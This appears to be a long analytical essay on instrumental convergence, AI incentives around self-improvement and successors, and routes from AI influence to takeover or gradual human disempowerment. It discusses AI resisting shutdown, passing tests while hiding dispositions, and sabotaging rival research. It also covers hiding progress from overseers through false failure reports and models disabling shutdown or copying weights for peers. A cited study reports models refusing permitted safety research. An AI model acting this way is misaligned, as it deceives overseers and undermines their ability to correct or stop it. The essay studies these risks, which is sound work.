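Most random agents will choose the veto if most are easy to please, and the boost if most are hard to please. Either could be the case when we know nothing about which outcomes the agents like. Predicting their choice therefore requires some knowledge of what their goals are like, and we started with none.

This difficulty matters less as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can veto and boost at will, so it gets the highest possible expected utility whatever its goals are. No real agent could have that much power, but coming close would be almost as attractive.

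Even then, an agent's willingness to try for near-absolute power depends on what it would get otherwise. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. If it expects 0.2 from leaving things as they are, it should try whenever its chance of success exceeds 20%, but if it expects 0.95, it should try only when that chance exceeds 95%. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power and pursuing power is risky and uses up resources. It would predict much more about a system with a good chance of overpowering everyone else.

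### Gallow's missing bias towards survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also uses decision theory and randomly selected desires, but he derives much less of Bostrom's list. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, tends to leave less to chance, to keep her present desires and to choose options that give her more choices later.

Simple averages show where such biases can come from. Let Sia value each possible future at a random number between 0 and 1.

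- *Less left to chance.* Suppose two options each lead to a definite future and a third is a coin toss between two other futures. The coin toss is best only 29% of the time, not a third of the time, because averaging two values makes a very high score less likely.
- *More choices later.* An option that lets her pick between two futures later will beat an option with one fixed future two times out of three.
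- *Keeping her desires.* If she keeps her desires until she makes that later choice, she gets the better of the two futures, worth 2/3 on average. If new random desires replace them, her choice will be no better than a coin toss by her present standards, worth 1/2.

Survival has no such advantage in a single choice. Sia's desires concern whole futures, including those in which she no longer exists. If she survives in one future and not in another, she is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow concludes that "we should not give better than even odds" to her making choices that promote her own survival.

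One reply is that survival usually brings more choices later, which Gallow says Sia will tend to favour. Tarsney's argument about the destroyed agent also links survival to later choices. Thorstad reports Gallow's answer that a tendency to keep options open isn't a tendency to make them as secure as possible, and that disempowering people might even close options, since it would leave Sia with fewer agents to interact with.

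Clark gives a reply that doesn't depend on desires being random, or on any other assumption about how goals are distributed. If a goal takes a year to achieve and someone shuts the agent down after a month, the agent achieves less of it. But Clark accepts that his argument gives only the direction of the incentive to avoid shutdown, not its size. It also applies only to agents that regard their goals as settled and see no value in human correction.

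Gallow and Clark imagine different kinds of desire. Gallow's agent, Sia, has desires about entire futures, in which her own existence is one detail among many. Clark's agent has a project to carry out. Today's commercial agents are closer to Clark's, because developers train them to complete tasks. That gives them some reason to keep running until the task is done, but none afterwards.

### Dreamland and the problem with counting

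Thorstad challenges the theorem of Turner and colleagues by changing their example. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland, but nothing it does there is more harmful than counting sheep. In the original example, the agent could settle in four states. If Dreamland has 100 states, it can now settle in 103, and the best of these is in Dreamland for 97% of relabellings. The reasoning that implied the agent would avoid shutdown now implies that it will enter Dreamland and do nothing harmful.

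Thorstad argues that if Turner and colleagues accept this prediction, developers could easily solve the problem by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for that answer, but it undermines the original argument, because if splitting one state into 100 makes no difference to the agent, the number of states isn't a good guide to its behaviour.

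A defender could reply that nobody would pay for an agent that retires to Dreamland to count sheep, so developers would keep training it until it cared about something else. The defender could add that states should count separately only if agents trained for useful work would care about the difference. By that standard, shutdown is one state and the working world contains a great many. These replies are a reasonable way to rescue the theorem, but they rely on a judgement about what AI systems will care about, which the theorem was supposed to do without.

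Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by relabelling its rewards. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder as options would create many more relabellings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, if an AI system accepts shutdown, that isn't a matter of luck just because it would resist under most shuffled versions of its goals. It learned its goals from training that was at least partly designed to produce them.

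Krakovna and Kramar give the best available answer. They shuffle only the rewards that training left undetermined, whereas Thorstad's upbringing gave him plenty of evidence about robbery. Their answer works to the extent that a system's future situations are unlike its past ones, but fails if systems generalise sensibly from what they have learned, as Thorstad expects language models to do. Mathematics can't settle that disagreement, but experiments on how trained systems behave in unfamiliar conditions could help.

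### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's analysis supports best. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal makes no mistake in pursuing its goals. Suppose an agent has the goal of looking after a forest and drops that goal at noon. It looks after the trees until noon and neglects them only afterwards, when it no longer wants them to grow. It therefore never neglects the means to a goal it has at the time.

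The reply is that the agent may have to decide before noon. If someone offers it a software update at 11.59 that would remove its interest in forests, it still wants the trees to grow when it considers the offer. It can foresee that accepting would leave fewer trees, so it has a reason to refuse. Häggström's paperclip maker compares goals in this way, and so do agents in standard models of expected utility, because the value of an action in those models depends on all its foreseeable consequences.

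The reply assumes that the agent cares now about what happens after its goal has changed. An agent that only tries to act well by the goal it has at each moment would have no reason to refuse the update. The reply also doesn't apply to an agent whose goals drift gradually without any decision. The timing problem therefore shows that whether an agent preserves its goal depends on what kind of agent it is, and that a minimal idea of rationality isn't enough to establish that it will.

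### From a tendency to a particular system

The theorems support expecting an agent about whose goals people know very little to tend to favour positions that leave it able to do more, if it is competent and its choices have lasting effects. An agent might also dislike power for its own sake, but Tarsney argues that someone with no information has no reason to think this more likely than an attraction to power. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". He also says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

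The theorems also don't establish that an agent with more power leaves people with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order, in his sense, without reducing the others' power. He thinks that when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one agent's gain in power probably does reduce the others' power at least partly, but he doesn't prove it. Turner and colleagues also leave open when power-seeking would disempower others.

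For a particular system, the tendency is best treated as a starting estimate that evidence can change. Suppose that someone knows nothing about a system and uses the 18 out of 24 cases in the earlier example to estimate a 75% chance that it would resist shutdown. Developers then test it by ordering it to stop. A system that accepts shutdown always complies, while one inclined to resist complies only one time in five. If the system complies once, the chance that it is inclined to resist falls to 38%, and if it complies in three independent tests, the chance falls to about 2%. But if a system inclined to resist can recognize tests and always complies during them, the estimate stays at 75% however many it passes.

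## What an AI with its own ends would want from technology

An AI system with its own ends would probably want better technology, an instrumental goal that Bostrom calls "technological perfection". A system that wants to prove theorems would benefit from faster algorithms, and one that wants to build things would benefit from engineering methods that use less material and energy.

An agent benefits from a new technology only if the gains exceed what it takes to adopt it, including the work of learning to use it and fitting it in with what the agent already has. Suppose a new chip would make an AI 20% faster, but the AI would first have to spend a year rewriting its software. If the AI then used the chip for only two years, it would gain less than half a year's work from the year it spent.

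Bostrom makes his strongest claim about a *singleton*, an agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world. It would have reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world, probably including spacecraft that copy themselves. But it might leave a technology undeveloped because it had no use for it, had promised not to build it, or feared that the technology would make rebellion easier. It would also have less reason to hurry, since it would have no arms race to win. Bostrom accepts that rivals complicate these incentives in ways that nobody fully understands.

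An interest in better technology therefore doesn't determine whether an AI would speed up progress, slow it down or redirect it.

### The AI's own alignment problem

The most useful technology an AI could develop may be a better AI. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

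Salib, a law professor, argues instead in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI that builds a more capable system faces the same danger as people do, because the new system may not share its goals. In his example, people train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal into clips. It then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The company would consider the successor an improvement, while the first AI would think it wastes metal that could have been bent. The first AI couldn't easily prevent this by copying its real goals into the successor, because those goals are spread across billions of numbers that it may not be able to interpret.

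An AI that modifies itself faces the same problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goals. An AI that didn't reason this way might rush into the improvements Salib expects it to avoid.

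Salib thinks AI will first be able to recognise this danger, then to improve itself, and only later to align the result. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

This prediction is weaker for improvements that would hardly affect an AI's goals, such as running on faster chips or using more memory. Salib replies that an AI would need to build factories to make better chips, which people might notice, and that thinking much faster could itself change its priorities. But people already build faster chips for AI, so an AI wouldn't need to build factories in secret.

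An AI could also advance AI capabilities gradually. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-level systems might start by building a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that an AI could reuse the methods that produced it, which should make it easier to build something similar to itself.

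Manheim's essay gives AI systems another reason to refuse, because they would be building their own replacements and companies discard old models. This matters only to an AI that cares about its own survival. Bostrom thinks that because software can copy itself exactly, an AI may care more about the continuity of its goals than about the survival of any one copy. Salib likewise accepts that an AI might gladly make way for a perfectly aligned successor.

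### How safe a successor would have to be

Suppose an AI would achieve 1 unit of what it values if it carried on alone. A successor would achieve 2 units if it kept the AI's goal, which has probability *q*, and none otherwise. Building the successor would yield 2*q* units on average, so it is the better choice only if *q* is above 0.5. If the successor could achieve ten times as much as the AI alone, *q* would need to exceed only 0.1, but if it could achieve only 10% more, *q* would need to exceed about 0.91. An AI that reasoned like this would accept a greater risk of its successor losing the goal when the possible gain was larger.

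It may be too harsh to assume that a successor with different goals is worth nothing. If it would still be worth half a unit by the original AI's standards, the original AI does better by building it when *q* is above one third.

Small steps don't automatically make the gamble safer. An AI could double its abilities in ten steps of about 7% each, but each step would be worth taking only if it had at least a 93% chance of preserving the AI's goal. At 93% per step, the goal would survive all ten steps only about half the time, which is no better than a single doubling that was barely worth the risk. If the AI could raise the chance to 99% per step by checking each successor carefully, the goal would survive all ten about 90% of the time.

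### Rivals

A rival that may build a powerful AI anyway makes waiting less attractive. Let *p* be the chance that, if the AI waits, a rival's system leaves it with nothing. Waiting is then worth 1 − *p*. If building first would remove this danger, the AI should build when 2*q* > 1 − *p*, so the threshold is

q > (1−p)/2.

If building first would only halve the danger, the successor would face a risk of *p*/2, and the threshold would be higher.

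| Danger from the rival if the AI waits | Lowest acceptable *q* if building first removes the danger | Lowest acceptable *q* if building first halves the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 44% |
| 60% | 20% | 29% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% |

At 90%, an AI could rationally build a successor that would almost certainly abandon its goal. But building first offers no protection if the rival would be just as dangerous either way, so in that case the threshold stays at 50%.

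Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds that whether to start recursive self-improvement also depends on whether a second project adds to the danger. He models two parties, such as companies or countries, but the same reasoning could apply to AIs. Each party gains 1 unit by starting a project. Suppose either all such projects are disastrous or none are, so a second adds no risk, and the expected damage to each party is 1.5 from one project or two. A party that starts alone loses 0.5 overall, so neither should go first. But once one has started, the other loses 1.5 by holding back and only 0.5 by joining in. If each project instead adds its own damage of 1.5, neither party should start, whatever the other does.

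An AI could also hold back a rival. If sabotage cut the danger in the table from 60% to 10%, the AI would do better to wait unless *q* were above 45%. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results that lead them to dead ends. However, people might discover the sabotage and shut the AI down.

Cooperation would be less risky. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate more easily than people, because they could show each other their code or because copies of one system could predict each other's choices. The first few systems able to improve themselves would also have few others to persuade. But people would keep building new systems, and Manheim concedes that a company could retrain a model until it stopped refusing. Some commenters on his essay also expect AIs to make the excuse people make now, that somebody else will go ahead anyway.

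### How today's models treat other models

Claude already does much of the work of building later Claude models, and progress at Anthropic has sped up. The plateau that Salib predicted hasn't appeared so far. This doesn't refute his argument about incentives, because today's models may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten, and they don't decide whether their companies build successors.

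*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 each played a research assistant in a simulated AI company. The assistant had to improve, change or monitor a model's behaviour, and in some tasks that model was the assistant itself. Every task offered ways to do the work badly on purpose. An automated grader flagged some possible sabotage, but people who reviewed a sample of the flagged cases found only false alarms.

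Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help, objecting among other things to research that would reduce models' autonomy or contribute directly to their own training. Salib's argument predicts refusals like these, but training that made the models wary of ethically questionable requests would also produce them. Souly and colleagues found that whether a model refused generally depended on the purpose of the research. An AI that wanted to protect secret goals might do better to accept the job and influence the result than to refuse openly.

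The tests could have missed a model that sabotages work only when it is confident it won't be caught. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for pre-release Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a more direct question about successors, in which a model can choose to secretly pass its own values to its successor while convincing evaluators that the successor follows the official specification. The model's answer can show what it chooses in a hypothetical case, which is weaker evidence than its behavior when it actually helps train another model.

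Models may not treat other AIs as competitors. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model without being given that goal. Their methods included disabling shutdown processes and copying out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This seems to conflict with Salib's view that AIs would fear one another. But protecting an existing model is different from helping to build a stronger one, and keeping peers running might delay their replacement.

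### Patience and expected lifetime

Suppose an AI could build a successor today with a 60% chance of preserving its goal, or spend ten years on safety work and raise the chance to 90%. As before, the successor would achieve twice as much per year, and the AI would keep working in the meantime. If each year counts 10% less than the one before, waiting is worth 1.28 times as much as never building a successor, and building now is worth 1.2 times as much, so the AI should wait. If each year counts 20% less, waiting is worth only 1.09 times as much, while building now is still worth 1.2 times as much, so the AI should build now.

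A short expected lifetime has a similar effect. A 20% chance each year that people will end the project makes each year count 20% less than the one before, even for an AI that is otherwise perfectly patient. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within months would have even more reason to hurry, particularly if its successor would be harder to switch off.

However, impatience favours only some kinds of progress. If an AI discounts future benefits by 20% a year, a benefit twenty years away is worth about 1% as much to it as the same benefit today, compared with 82% if it discounts by 1% a year. An impatient AI might rush to build its successor but have no interest in a power source that takes decades to develop.

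An AI might also become less patient as a decision approaches. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which GPT-4o's choices fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, where a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Suppose an AI divides a reward's value by one plus the number of years until it arrives. It can have a risky successor worth 10 in five years or a safer one worth 16 in six. Today these are worth 1.7 and 2.3, so it plans to wait for the safer one. Five years later they are worth 10 and 8, and it chooses the risky one. GPT-4o is an old model, and its choices are weak evidence about future systems, but the example shows how an AI could sincerely plan to be careful and then change its mind.

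### Technologies that would threaten the AI

An AI would have reason to delay inventions that would make its position worse, even if it wanted fast progress elsewhere. A singleton might avoid developing weapons that could destroy its work if it lost control of them. An AI that people could still switch off would have more to fear from better ways to detect deception, monitor its actions or read its goals from its internal workings.

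Tools for reading an AI's goals would also be useful to the AI, because it would need them to check a successor's goals. It might therefore try to develop them in secret. Research on these tools might then seem stalled to people while the AI was making rapid progress. If the AI ran many of the experiments, it could create that impression by reporting failures or suggesting that researchers work on something else.

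### Technologies it would favour or neglect

Nobody has observed which fields such an AI would favour, so we can only infer them from its incentives. Computing power would let it think more and run more copies of itself, and energy would power its computers and any physical work. Robots would let it build and repair things without hiring people. It would also have reason to develop self-maintaining supply chains, in which machines mine the materials, make the chips and replace worn parts, because otherwise a strike or a ban could stop its work.

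Medicine and agriculture would matter less to an AI with its own ends, unless its goals involved living things. While it depended on human workers, it would have a limited interest in keeping them fed and healthy. If a power station's staff each worked 220 days a year, a treatment that saved each of them five sick days a year would give the AI only about 2% more labour. A robot that could do half of their jobs would be far more useful.

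The AI might still develop medicines, either to earn money for chips or to persuade people that it was useful. Its choice of projects might therefore look much like an ordinary company's while it needed people's money, labour or permission.

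## How influence over technology could become control of the physical world

An AI system that needs people's money, labour and permission doesn't control the physical world, however much research it does. It could design a better power station, but people would still have to approve the plans, sell the land and pour the concrete. The argument for catastrophe depends on AI overcoming this reliance on people. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) writes of superhuman AI that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it".

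An AI could take power if it gained a lead large enough to override all opposition. People could also give it power gradually, handing over one decision after another because AI made those decisions better and more cheaply, until companies and governments no longer depended on human work or consent.

### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls an overwhelming lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* gives his definition from *Superintelligence* as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whoever had one could establish a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as any world order with a single highest decision-maker that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton need not be an AI. A world government, democratic or tyrannical, would also count.

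World domination by a government with obedient AI might be terrible for almost everyone, but some people would still be in charge. Aguirre doubts they would stay in charge for long, because he expects AI of this kind to absorb power rather than give it to its owners. People who want their country to win an AI race usually assume the advantage would belong to the government.

To dominate the world, an AI would need a technical lead, the physical means to use it, and enough time before others reacted. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes a common argument that such a lead is unlikely. According to that argument, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Growth should therefore resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many competitors who trade with each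 other and steal each other's ideas. If one of them pulled ahead, the others would form a coalition against it.

The objection is weaker if progress is very fast, because the same lead in time is then a larger lead in technology. If AI made technology advance at ten times its normal pace, a project one year behind would be behind by ten years of normal progress. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* claims that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. It had technology the Iraqis could understand, such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked better at night and in dust storms.

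But the coalition had already manufactured those weapons and shipped them to the Gulf. Designs alone would have destroyed no tanks. An AI with a technical lead would also have to build things, and rivals might notice. Suppose it needs *B* months to build enough equipment, rivals take *D* months to notice, and they need another *R* months to respond effectively. It succeeds only if

*B* < *D* + *R*.

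If *B* is 24 months, *D* is 6 and *R* is 12, the rivals are ready six months before the AI. If automated factories cut *B* to 9 months, the AI is ready nine months before the rivals. An attack on computer networks would need almost no manufacturing, so *B* could be close to zero. But breaking into a mine's computers would not give the AI the workers it needs to dig the ore.

The rivals could also respond without matching the AI's technology, by cutting the electricity to a data centre or bombing it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) suggests that even a purely selfish AI might decide that seizing the Earth wasn't worth the risk if people had sufficiently destructive weapons that could survive a first strike. The Gulf War is a poor guide to a conflict between nuclear powers because Iraq had no such weapons.

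An AI would not need complete domination to cause a catastrophe. For example, an AI that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would never have had a decisive strategic advantage. Whether an AI would attack depends on its goals and alternatives as well as its abilities.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without losing a conflict, through small improvements in AI, with no sudden jump in ability and no plan by AI systems to seize power. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and governments currently serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems explicitly, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because none of the systems can work without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the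 implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, much less of that income would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to cater to them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complicated ones, but AI might be able to do those too.

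Automation could appear to benefit workers for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI companies to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens' cooperation less. If a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on workers and a tenth of them stop work in protest, it loses 9% of its revenue. If it gets only 10% from workers, it loses 1%. AI could also do the work of police and soldiers, who can now refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

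Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins the people who believe it tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers.

People might try to use one of these systems to fix another, but that could shift the problem instead of solving it. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for income, while the government would depend less on them. Companies enriched by AI could also spend money lobbying against new rules.

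### How people could lose control to obedient AI

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to have goals of its own. Imagine two wholesalers that order stock with the same AI, which only tries to fill in the orders correctly. Both companies pay staff to check every order, which adds 3% to their costs, and both have a profit margin of 2%. If one stops checking and passes the savings on to its customers, the other will lose money if it matches the lower prices. It will have to stop checking too or go out of business.

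The decision then becomes hard to undo. Young people have little reason to learn a trade that AI is about to take over, and companies have little reason to train them. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. After twenty years the wholesaler might find no one who can do the ordering, even though no AI would object to being replaced.

Such changes could begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing it.

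Kulveit and colleagues point out that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows the goals it was given. This is weak steering on the largest scale. Research would go towards whatever the most productive companies and governments needed, and those needs might have less and less to do with people.

### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a scenario in which automated companies could stop needing people. Competing software firms sell an assistant that advises managers, and managers soon find that it can do nearly their whole job. Another company develops a version that does engineering and can improve the management assistant. Robots take over the physical work. Most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments, and almost everything becomes cheaper. Companies that insist on keeping human workers close because they can't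 match their automated competitors' prices.

The fastest companies prefer to deal with other fast companies. Mining, construction, electricity, freight and manufacturing firms start supplying each other, until they can operate without outside input. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a *production web*. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are causing harm, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down without great hardship.

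Critch's earlier post on the same idea, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the story in three versions. In the first, AI replaces managers before engineers. In the second, it replaces engineers first, and in the third, banks automate as well. All three end the same way because competition pushes every company towards faster production. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler soon catches up. Correcting a single AI system or company might likewise change very little.

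However, the story is an imperfect example of disempowerment by AI without goals of its own, because the companies' software learns objectives by imitating business leaders, and those objectives turn out to conflict with human survival. One objection is that a company whose AI truly served its shareholders would never use its resources against them, so misalignment must be the cause of the harm.

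The objection leaves out the harm that companies do to each other's shareholders. Suppose 100 companies share a river. Each could earn an extra £10 million by taking more water, but this would cost the shareholders of all 100 companies a total of £30 million, split equally among the 100 groups. A company's own shareholders would gain £10 million and lose only £0.3 million, so an AI that served them perfectly would recommend taking the water. If every company did so, each group of shareholders would gain £10 million and lose £30 million.

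People already face problems like this and often solve them with laws and agreements. AI might help negotiate better ones. The example is therefore alarming mainly if governments have also stopped responding to their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. Critch and Russell use it to show that automated systems can cause damage for which no one in particular is responsible. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards because they still ran the exchanges.

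### Resistance to gradual change

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would also interpret what was happening, argue about it and organise against it, and their resistance could slow the process, reverse it or take it in an unexpected direction. Expectations alone can have large effects. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before such AI exists.

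Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies and countries that held back would lose ground to those that didn't, and that AI could make protest less effective. These arguments explain why resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would. Jedlička's historical examples are also inconclusive, because opponents of earlier technologies could always withhold labour that someone needed. The timing of resistance may matter most, since a strike is a powerful threat while employers still need the strikers.

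### Electricity and chips

AI still depends on people to build its data centres and supply them with power. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It projected about 945 TWh for 2030, just under 3%, which implies growth of about 15% a year. The increase of 530 TWh is about what 60 sites would use in a year if each drew one gigawatt continuously.

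Three per cent of the world's electricity is not a large share, but it is hard to deliver quickly to the right places. According to the agency, developers can build a data centre in two to three years, but new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and the agency thought about a fifth of planned data centres were at risk of delay.

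Chips are another constraint. Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware, and an AI that relied on their factories would also need the people who work in them. Better algorithms could get more out of each chip, but they wouldn't mine copper or replace a burnt-out transformer. For now, these shortages limit both a rapid takeover and a gradual one.

### The industrial explosion

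Robots that could build more robots might remove these limits. *The Industrial Explosion* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2025), a paper for Forethought, describes a feedback loop in physical production like the one in AI research. It could start with AI telling human workers what to do and how to do it better. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, factories and power stations. Eventually, much smaller machines might copy themselves even faster.

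An economy that needs human workers can't grow much faster than the combined growth of its workforce and productivity. At 3% a year, it takes about 23 years to double. A set of robots and factories that could reproduce itself in one year would double every year and be about a thousand times larger after ten years. If copying took three years, it would be only about ten times larger after the same period. The argument therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to copy everything, including the mines, chip factories and power stations as well as the robots.

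An industrial explosion also depends on how much of the production process robots can reproduce, because partly automated production hits the same limit as partly automated research. The robots must be able to do nearly everything, including repairing the machines that make the chips.

No physical law rules out an industrial system that builds copies of itself, since plants and animals already do this from common materials. But nobody has built one, and early versions would probably break down in ways that engineers could discover only by running them. They would also need land, ore and permits. Until machines can maintain their whole supply chain, people can interrupt production at the steps they still perform. After that, an AI in control of the system could expand it without buying anyone's labour, which would take the AI much of the way from designing technology to running the world.

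### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, and they think its effects on the economy will probably take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

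Forecasts often merge invention, product development and adoption, which are separate stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a new kind of language model. Companies then turn it into products, and users adopt them and reorganise their work around them. Invention can be very fast while adoption stays slow. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades because owners first had to redesign their buildings, production lines and ways of managing workers.

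Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospital staff have to test a diagnostic tool on their own patients, because a good examination score doesn't show that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used system for predicting sepsis that turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took many years to get from promising demonstrations to regular service because developers had to gather evidence on real roads. More intelligence doesn't necessarily shorten such trials, since some knowledge comes only from using a product.

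Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can affect the world only through the access people give it, so they would focus on limiting that access rather than perfecting every system's goals. Companies already restrict employees and software through audits, monitoring and permission to use only what a task requires. As AI took over more tasks, people would spend more of their working time deciding what it should do and checking that it had done it. Competition would not always reward recklessness, because a company whose product injured people could lose its customers and its licence.

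Jedlička cites a similar idea from the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to a door. Inventors open it, but people still decide whether to go through. The survey in which nine out of ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, at least for the past three years.

Supporters of the disempowerment argument can accept that capability is different from power and still worry that people will choose to give AI power. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to grant AI more access because those that insist on close supervision will fall behind. The checks that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might also become a formality if AI works too fast for people to follow. Regulators can make every company in a safety-critical industry pay for the same checks, but few rules stop a company from dropping them when AI orders stock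 or writes software.

Another reply is that a dangerous system might not need the whole economy to adopt it. AI companies use their own models first, much sooner than a hospital would, and a lead in AI research could develop there while most firms were still running trials. New companies built around AI could also replace old ones that were slow to reorganise. But AI laboratories and new companies would still have to wait for power lines and factories to be built. Narayanan and Kapoor's case looks stronger against a sudden change in the physical world than against gradual disempowerment, which could take decades and happen entirely through human decisions.

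### Which losses of power would be catastrophic

People can lose power in several ways, and some would be much worse than others. Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the ability to do things, from *power-over*, the ability to make someone else do what they otherwise wouldn't. If an AI gains power-over, someone necessarily comes under its power, but one party can gain power-to without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, while patients gain years of healthy life. The theorems about instrumental convergence mostly concern power-to.

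Bales then describes three forms of human disempowerment. *Domination* means that AI has illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. His paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions are also useful for gradual change.

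An AI might dominate people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. It would have to be strong enough to control them, but not so strong that it had nothing to gain from their labour and nothing to fear from their interference. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. Force might also be a poor method, since people could fight back with the help of other AI systems, and paying people might be cheaper than forcing them.

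An AI that wanted as many resources as possible might incapacitate people by taking what they needed, even if they were useless to it and no threat. Bales thinks this is most likely if the AI's goals cover long periods and large scales, but he doubts that AI will be so insatiable. He adds that many systems with modest goals might together consume too much. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome, in which automated industries outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

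Bales mostly sets aside how bad each form would be. Worldwide incapacitation would clearly be catastrophic, and if it lasted long enough to kill most people, a later recovery wouldn't change that. Domination varies more in severity. An AI that exploited some of its employees for a few years would seriously wrong them, but only domination that was widespread and very hard to escape would be a catastrophe for humanity.

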